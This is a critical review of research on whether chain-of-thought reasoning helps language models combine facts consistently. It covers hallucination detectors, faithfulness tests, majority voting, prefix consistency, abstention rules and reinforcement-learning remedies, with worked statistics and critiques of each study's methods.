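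The main experiment combined four open models, three step-by-step prompts, eight detectors, four sets of texts and two ways of marking answers. Detection got worse in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. The general effect is modest, since detection would have got worse in about half of the combinations by chance if the prompts had made no difference.

The effect was stronger for some detectors than for others. A detector that has the model judge its own answer got worse in 68 of 96 combinations, while EigenScore, which compares repeated samples, got worse in 48. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, one model cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" and raised its stated certainty in a wrong answer from 0.2 to 1.0. When the researchers sampled 15 answers, three named the right film, *The Kentuckian*. Sampling produces a new reasoning text each time, so it can reveal uncertainty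 that doesn't show in any single text. It still misses the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues described.

### Did the steps produce the answer?

A model's reasoning is faithful if it led the model to its answer, rather than justifying an answer the model would have given anyway. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. One of the test questions was whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model reasoned in continuous prose, wrote sub-questions and their answers in a single text, or answered each sub-question (what animal is he, how big is a Great Dane, how big is a pouch) in a separate call.

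The researchers then planted mistakes in the reasoning to see how often the final answer changed. They also measured how much accuracy fell when the prompt was biased, for example by a user suggesting an answer. The results are averages over 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

| | Accuracy | Answer changed by planted mistakes | Points lost to biased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 |
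| Sub-questions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 |
| Sub-questions in separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 |

Separate calls made the answer depend more on the steps and less on hints in the prompt, but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. A model that follows its written steps more closely also follows them when they are wrong, so a high faithfulness score partly measures how far one false fact can spread. This is a drawback if the model's recall is unstable.

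A more recent result looks like a strong example of the same trade-off. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) had four models solve 100 school mathematics problems, first with one reasoning path and then by majority vote over 5 or 20 paths. With five paths, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 78% to 74.3%, while its faithfulness score rose from 0.270 to 0.891.

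Neither change is good evidence of a trade-off. The fall in accuracy is well within chance (p = 0.581), and 74.3% isn't a possible score on 100 problems, so the count must exclude some of them. The faithfulness score has a deeper problem, because it treats a model as unfaithful when it can solve an easy problem with or without reasoning, even if it did use its written steps. Mehta asked for each answer again without reasoning and scored a path 1 if the two answers differed and 0 if they matched.

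Drawing more paths shouldn't change the average of such a score. Every path comes from the same prompt at the same temperature, so each is equally likely to differ from the direct answer. GPT-5.2 behaved as expected, with scores of 0.540, 0.510 and 0.499. Claude's jump to 0.891, followed by 0.661 with 20 paths, points to a fault in the measurement. For example, if many of its direct replies contained no readable number, they would have counted as different from every path. Mehta instead suggests that Claude overthinks when it reasons several times, but the model generates each path without access to the others, so one path can't lead it to doubt another.

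### One hundred questions

In two of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, a model that reasoned more gave more right answers, but it also gave more wrong answers and abstained less. Whether that counts as an improvement can depend on the choice of score. In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered SimpleQA questions with thinking off and then with a limit of 256 thinking tokens. In the other, GPT-5 answered FRAMES questions at minimal effort, which produced no reasoning tokens, and then at low effort.

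| | Gemini, off | Gemini, on | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 13 | 22 | 15 | 65 |
| Wrong | 29 | 48 | 10 | 15 |
| Declined | 58 | 30 | 75 | 20 |
| Right among attempted | 31% | 31% | 60% | 81% |
| F-score | 18% | 26% | 24% | 72% |
| Right minus wrong | −16 | −26 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong among those not right | 33% | 62% | 12% | 43% |

The F-score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those attempted. With c right answers, i wrong answers and n questions declined, the score is 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n).

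Thinking improved Gemini's accuracy and F-score because it attempted more questions. It was no more reliable when it answered, since it was right on 31% of attempted questions both with and without thinking. Its score fell if wrong answers were subtracted from right ones. GPT-5 clearly did become more reliable, but the last row makes it look far worse because there were so few questions left that it hadn't answered correctly.

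Artificial Analysis uses that last measure as its hallucination rate and the one above it as its net score. On *AA-Omniscience*, the previous version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model with a billion parameters can hardly have achieved that rate by knowing more than the others, so it must have declined to answer almost every question it didn't know the answer to.

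Among the strongest current models, Claude Fable 5.1 has a published accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, which imply about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Carbon has the higher net score, despite answering fewer questions correctly, because it gives far fewer wrong answers.

Whether the extra reasoning is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −w. With thinking, Gemini gave 9 more right answers and 19 more wrong ones, so its score changed by 9 − 19w, which is a gain only if w is below about 0.47. GPT-5's score changed by 50 − 5w, which is a gain if w is below 10.

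## Can the gain in combining facts be kept without losing consistency?

An ideal remedy would keep the correct answers that written steps add, leave answers about single facts as consistent as before, and require little extra computation. No published method has clearly done all three. Voting makes wrong answers more consistent as well as right ones. Declining to answer when two methods disagree loses many of the correct answers that the steps added. Rewarding a model for correct final answers has produced the best results, although the model may have been trained on the test questions.

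### Five votes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the simplest remedy, self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sample several chains of thought for one question and take the most common final answer, whatever the reasoning behind it. The idea is that sound lines of reasoning lead to the same answer even when they differ, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different answers.

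With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. It rose less on StrategyQA, from 75.3% to 81.6%. StrategyQA is closer to factual composition because a model has to work out which facts each yes-or-no question depends on.

With only two possible answers, the effect of voting is easy to calculate. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, at least three of five are right with probability

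10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| One run is right | A vote of five is right | Two single runs agree | Two votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 52% | 57% |
| 40% | 32% | 52% | 57% |

Suppose a model answers two-option questions by majority vote over five independent samples. Voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68% on questions where each sample is usually right, but lowers it from 40% to 32% where each is usually wrong. Agreement between repeated runs rises equally on both kinds. On a test split evenly between them, accuracy would stay at 50%, but the model would appear more consistent. With 25 votes, accuracy would be 85% on the first kind and 15% on the second, with 74% agreement on both.

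Questions of the second kind seem to be common. If PaLM had a 75% chance of answering each StrategyQA question correctly, a majority vote over 40 answers would have brought its accuracy close to 100%. Its accuracy was only 81.6%, so on most of the questions it missed, it must have been more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one.

Questions about names or dates have more than two possible answers, so the right answer only has to be the most common one to win a vote. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, choosing the most common of five sampled answers raises its accuracy to 51%, with ties broken at random.

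Voting separately on each wording can even lower paraphrase consistency. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a model gives the right one 90% of the time in one wording and 40% of the time in another. Single answers to the two wordings agree 42% of the time. With five votes on each, the majority answers agree only 32% of the time, because voting makes each wording's more common answer win more often, and here those answers differ. Pooling the votes from both wordings avoids this. Either way, five samples use about five times as many output tokens as one.

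### Rewriting the last quarter

To favor reliable answers in the vote, Wang and colleagues weighted each of PaLM's answers by the probability that the model assigned to the whole reply, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than equal votes, because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions.

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, found a more useful signal in whether an answer reappears when the model rewrites the last quarter of its reasoning. An answer that appears both times counts as a full vote, while one that appears only once counts as an eighth of a vote in the version that penalises changes most.

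They tested this on five open reasoning models and four sets of competition problems in mathematics and science. Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and problem set, by 7 to 60 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, 66.0% of right answers reappeared, compared with 22.3% of wrong ones.

This difference can reverse some of the errors that plain voting makes permanent. With two possible answers, a run whose answer changes gives both answers the same weight, so only the repeated answers matter. With enough runs, the right answer wins if

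p × r_C > (1 − p) × r_W

where r_C and r_W are the shares of right and wrong answers that reappear. For a question that single runs get right 40% of the time, the GPT-OSS-120B rates give 0.40 × 0.66 = 0.26 on the left and 0.60 × 0.223 = 0.13 on the right. The right answer would win even if single runs found it only 26% of the time. In practice the limit is probably higher, because Iwase and colleagues also found that right answers reappear less often on questions that a model usually gets wrong.

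The main result is that prefix consistency needed fewer tokens to get 99% of the benefit of plain voting: 4.6 times fewer in the median case and 21 times fewer in the best one. These reductions are so large partly because plain voting uses many tokens for little gain near the end. On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B with plain voting needed 45,000 tokens per problem to get three-quarters of the benefit and 2.5 million to get 99%. Prefix consistency cut the tokens needed for 99% by about 95%, but those needed for three-quarters by only about a third.

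None of these tests required a model to recall and combine facts. If a model writes a false date early on, the date stays in the text when the model rewrites the ending, so the wrong answer may well come back. Checking the facts in each text would catch such a date, but when Gekhman and colleagues selected texts that way, accuracy rose by little more than a point. There is some reason for optimism, though, because wrong answers reappeared less often in science than in mathematics. Iwase and colleagues suggest that science errors may come from gaps in knowledge, which would produce less stable answers than a consistent miscalculation.

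### "I don't know" when two methods disagree

Madhwal and colleagues use disagreement between a model's answers as a reason not to answer. The model answers a question directly, then again from a list of sub-questions. If the two final answers mean the same thing, the user receives the direct answer. Otherwise, the user receives "I don't know".

They score this rule as a detector of wrong direct answers. Precision is the share of withheld answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the rule withheld. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The table shows the results for GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the paper's F1 and AUROC values.

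| Reason for withholding the answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers "no" to "Are you sure?" | about 90% | about 24% | 0.38 |
| The model itself chooses "I don't know", after 15 examples | about 90% | about 16% | 0.27 |
| No answer gets four votes out of seven | 86% | 5% | 0.09 |
| The direct answer differs from the one reached by sub-questions | 75% | 59% | 0.66 |

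The disagreement rule catches far more errors than the others, but F1 overstates its lead. GPT-5.1 got 46% of these questions wrong, so withholding every answer would score an F1 of 0.63. For Qwen3-8B on the same set, withholding every answer would score 0.94, higher than the disagreement rule's 0.91. AUROC is fairer because a rule that always withholds scores 0.5. For GPT-5.1, the disagreement rule's AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.61 for "Are you sure?"

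The comparison also puts voting at a disadvantage, since four votes out of seven is a low threshold. Madhwal and colleagues ran a second test with four models, using the threshold that gave the best F1, which was six or seven votes. Voting then beat their rule for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.67 to 0.61, but still lost for the three weaker models. They chose the threshold on the test questions themselves, which favours voting somewhat.

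The rule also discards right answers. GPT-5.1 answered 152 of the 282 MuSiQue questions correctly when asked directly. The rule withheld about 24 of those answers, or 16%, along with about 77 of the 130 wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses w points, the rule changes the total score by 77w − 24, which is a gain when w is above about 0.3. The rule discarded only about 2% of GPT-5.1's right answers on the easier Mintaka set, but half of Llama 3.1 8B's right answers on FRAMES.

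The rule has another drawback for models that benefit most from sub-questions, because it also withholds every answer that the sub-questions corrected. Llama 3.3 70B gained 27 points on Bamboogle from the sub-questions, but its two answers agreed on only 48.0% of the questions. Both methods gave the right answer on about 41% of all questions.

| Llama 3.3 70B on Bamboogle, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
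|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the answer from the list | 72 | 28 | 0 |
| Answer only if both methods agree | 41 | 7 | 52 |

The remaining answers are right about 86% of the time, but the gain from the list is lost. The rule scores better than the list alone only if a wrong answer does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

The rule also cannot catch an error that both methods share. This probably explains its weak result for GPT-5.1 on CRAG, where the model often repeated a wrong answer. The rule's F1 there was 0.53, compared with 0.66 for the "Are you sure?" check. Withholding an answer when either check flagged it raised F1 to 0.75.

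The rule uses 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, compared with 1.3 times for "Are you sure?". The rule also needs a correct list of sub-questions. Madhwal and colleagues asked each question in only one wording, so their results don't show whether the answers kept under the rule would stay the same if the question were paraphrased.

### Rewarding the answer or imitating the reasoning

Training could prevent inconsistent answers rather than filter them out afterwards. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model whose answers about single facts became less stable under their step-by-step prompt. They compared imitation with reinforcement learning, using the same composed questions of depth 2 and 4 and adjusting the same small set of added parameters for both.

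In imitation, the model learns to reproduce a given text token by token. One version used only the right answers, and another used written reasoning followed by the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning. It produced eight replies to each question. A reply earned 1 point for a right final answer and up to 0.2 for correct formatting, and lost a small amount for copying the template. The score did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound. Training then made replies more likely if they scored above the average of the eight.

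| Training | Atomic stability | Residual failure, depth 2 | Residual failure, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 12.0% | 69.8% |
| Imitating answers | 85.3% | 19.0% | 63.8% |
| Imitating reasoning and answers | 85.8% | 23.5% | 76.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 4.2% | 24.5% |

Imitating the reasoning left the model seven points worse at depth 4 than no training. If about 50 questions passed the gates, seven points is only three or four questions, which could be chance. The 52-point gap between imitation and reinforcement learning is far too large to be chance. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned what reasoning looks like without learning to reach the right answer.

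The next experiments varied the depths used in the reinforcement learning. The runs labelled "longer" lasted twice as many rounds and also adjusted twice as many parameters. Atomic stability stayed within a point or two of the baseline in every case.

| Depths in training | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2, 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
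| 2, 4, 6 | 4.0% | 24.1% | 52.4% | 76.9% |
| 2, 4, 6, longer | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, longer | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

The failure rate fell steeply at the depths included in training and much less at the others. At depth 8, it stayed above 70% until training included that depth. Yu and colleagues conclude that skill at one depth transfers only weakly to the next.

Memorised answers would produce the same pattern. The three training sets contained 120, 210 and 300 questions. The test set, D4v2, has 30 questions of depth 2 and 90 each of depths 4, 6 and 8, so it has exactly 120 questions up to depth 4, 210 up to depth 6 and 300 in total. The paper describes no separate training questions. If the researchers trained the model on the test questions, it could have learned many of the answers without getting better at combining dates.

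The score at depth 6 after training on depths 2 and 4 is better evidence, because those questions were new to the model. The failure rate fell from 78.9% (30 of 38 questions) to 59.5%, which is consistent with 22 of 37 or 25 of 42. If there were no real improvement, chance alone would still produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

In another comparison in the paper, the shorter training run on depths 2, 4 and 6 raised the number of stable and correct answers from 63 to 101, whereas the step-by-step prompt had lowered it to 40. The number of questions that passed the gates hardly changed, from 182 to 192, so the model still knew the single facts. But all 38 additional stable and correct answers came at the trained depths, and the count at depth 8 stayed at nine.

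After the same training, Llama 3 8B had a failure rate of 17.9% at depth 4. Yu and colleagues call this a replication, but they give no score for the model before training, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

Reinforcement learning is nevertheless the most promising of these remedies. The training runs took one to five hours on a single consumer graphics card, and the trained model needs no extra samples when it answers. A fair test would be to train the model on questions about half of the 79 facts and test it on questions about the rest.

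### Training on reworded questions

Yu and colleagues rewarded correct answers but did not reward giving the same answer when a question was reworded. Other researchers have trained models directly for this consistency, but most have not measured how well those models combine facts.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that doesn't need labelled answers. It puts each question to a model in several prompt formats and trains the model towards the answer that most formats produce, skipping questions without a majority. Over 11 data sets, most of them classification tasks, agreement between formats rose by 11.6 points on average and the F1 score by 8.9. The method has the same weakness as voting, because it also trains the model towards the majority answer when that answer is wrong.

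In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trains a model to answer more consistently by writing out steps in which it restates a multiple-choice question, paraphrases it and checks that it would choose the same option again. Choi measures consistency by the standard deviation of a model's accuracy on a question across three wordings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average standard deviation fell from 22 to 16 points on general knowledge and from 26 to 20 on mathematics. Accuracy rose slightly on general knowledge but fell from 73.8% to 68.5% on mathematics.

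Choi built the test from questions that this same Llama model had answered inconsistently, which makes its results after training look better than they should. Mistral 7B is a fairer case, and its accuracy on mathematics rose from 34.4% to 40.5%, but its answers became slightly less consistent.

*Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) changes only how a model draws its tokens. Drawing a token at random is equivalent to adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest. If two wordings of a question share the same noise, the model is more likely to pick the same token for both when the top scores are close. The full method made answers to reworded prompts up to 10% more alike, with no training and almost no extra computation. But sharing the noise doesn't by itself make any answer more likely to be right.

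Researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland measured consistency and accuracy on multi-hop questions in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025). Their model answers several paraphrases of each question and earns one reward for correct answers and another for answers that resemble those it gave to the other paraphrases. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on three question sets. Accuracy is the share of replies that contain the right answer. Agreement is how often a language model judged that replies to different wordings of a question, with the same documents supplied, conveyed the same information.

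| | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 42% | 42% | 48% |
| HotpotQA, agreement | 71.9% | 68.9% | 88.2% |
| MuSiQue, accuracy | 12% | 19% | 25% |
| MuSiQue, agreement | 69.7% | 67.7% | 92.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy | 37% | 41% | 40% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, agreement | 76.4% | 67.8% | 95.5% |

The step-by-step prompt raised accuracy on two of the three datasets but lowered agreement on all three. Training raised both accuracy and agreement on all three. Nearly all the accuracy scores in the paper are whole percentages, which would fit tests of about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The accuracy measure also favours long replies, because it counts any reply that contains the right answer as correct. The step-by-step prompt did worse than the ordinary one on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA when replies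 had to match the answer exactly.

The two rewards also seem to work better together. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-3B scored 53.2 on word overlap when rewarded for agreement alone, 56.0 when rewarded for accuracy alone and 66.0 when rewarded for both. Agreement between wordings was also highest with both rewards, at 81.8%.

However, all of these questions came with retrieved documents, so the model could read many of the facts instead of recalling them. The researchers also didn't check whether it knew the individual facts. Their method may make a model better at joining facts, better at finding them in a document, or more likely to give a short answer in the expected form. Answering a closed-book question, such as ranking four events, would require the first of these, but the experiment can't separate it from the other two.
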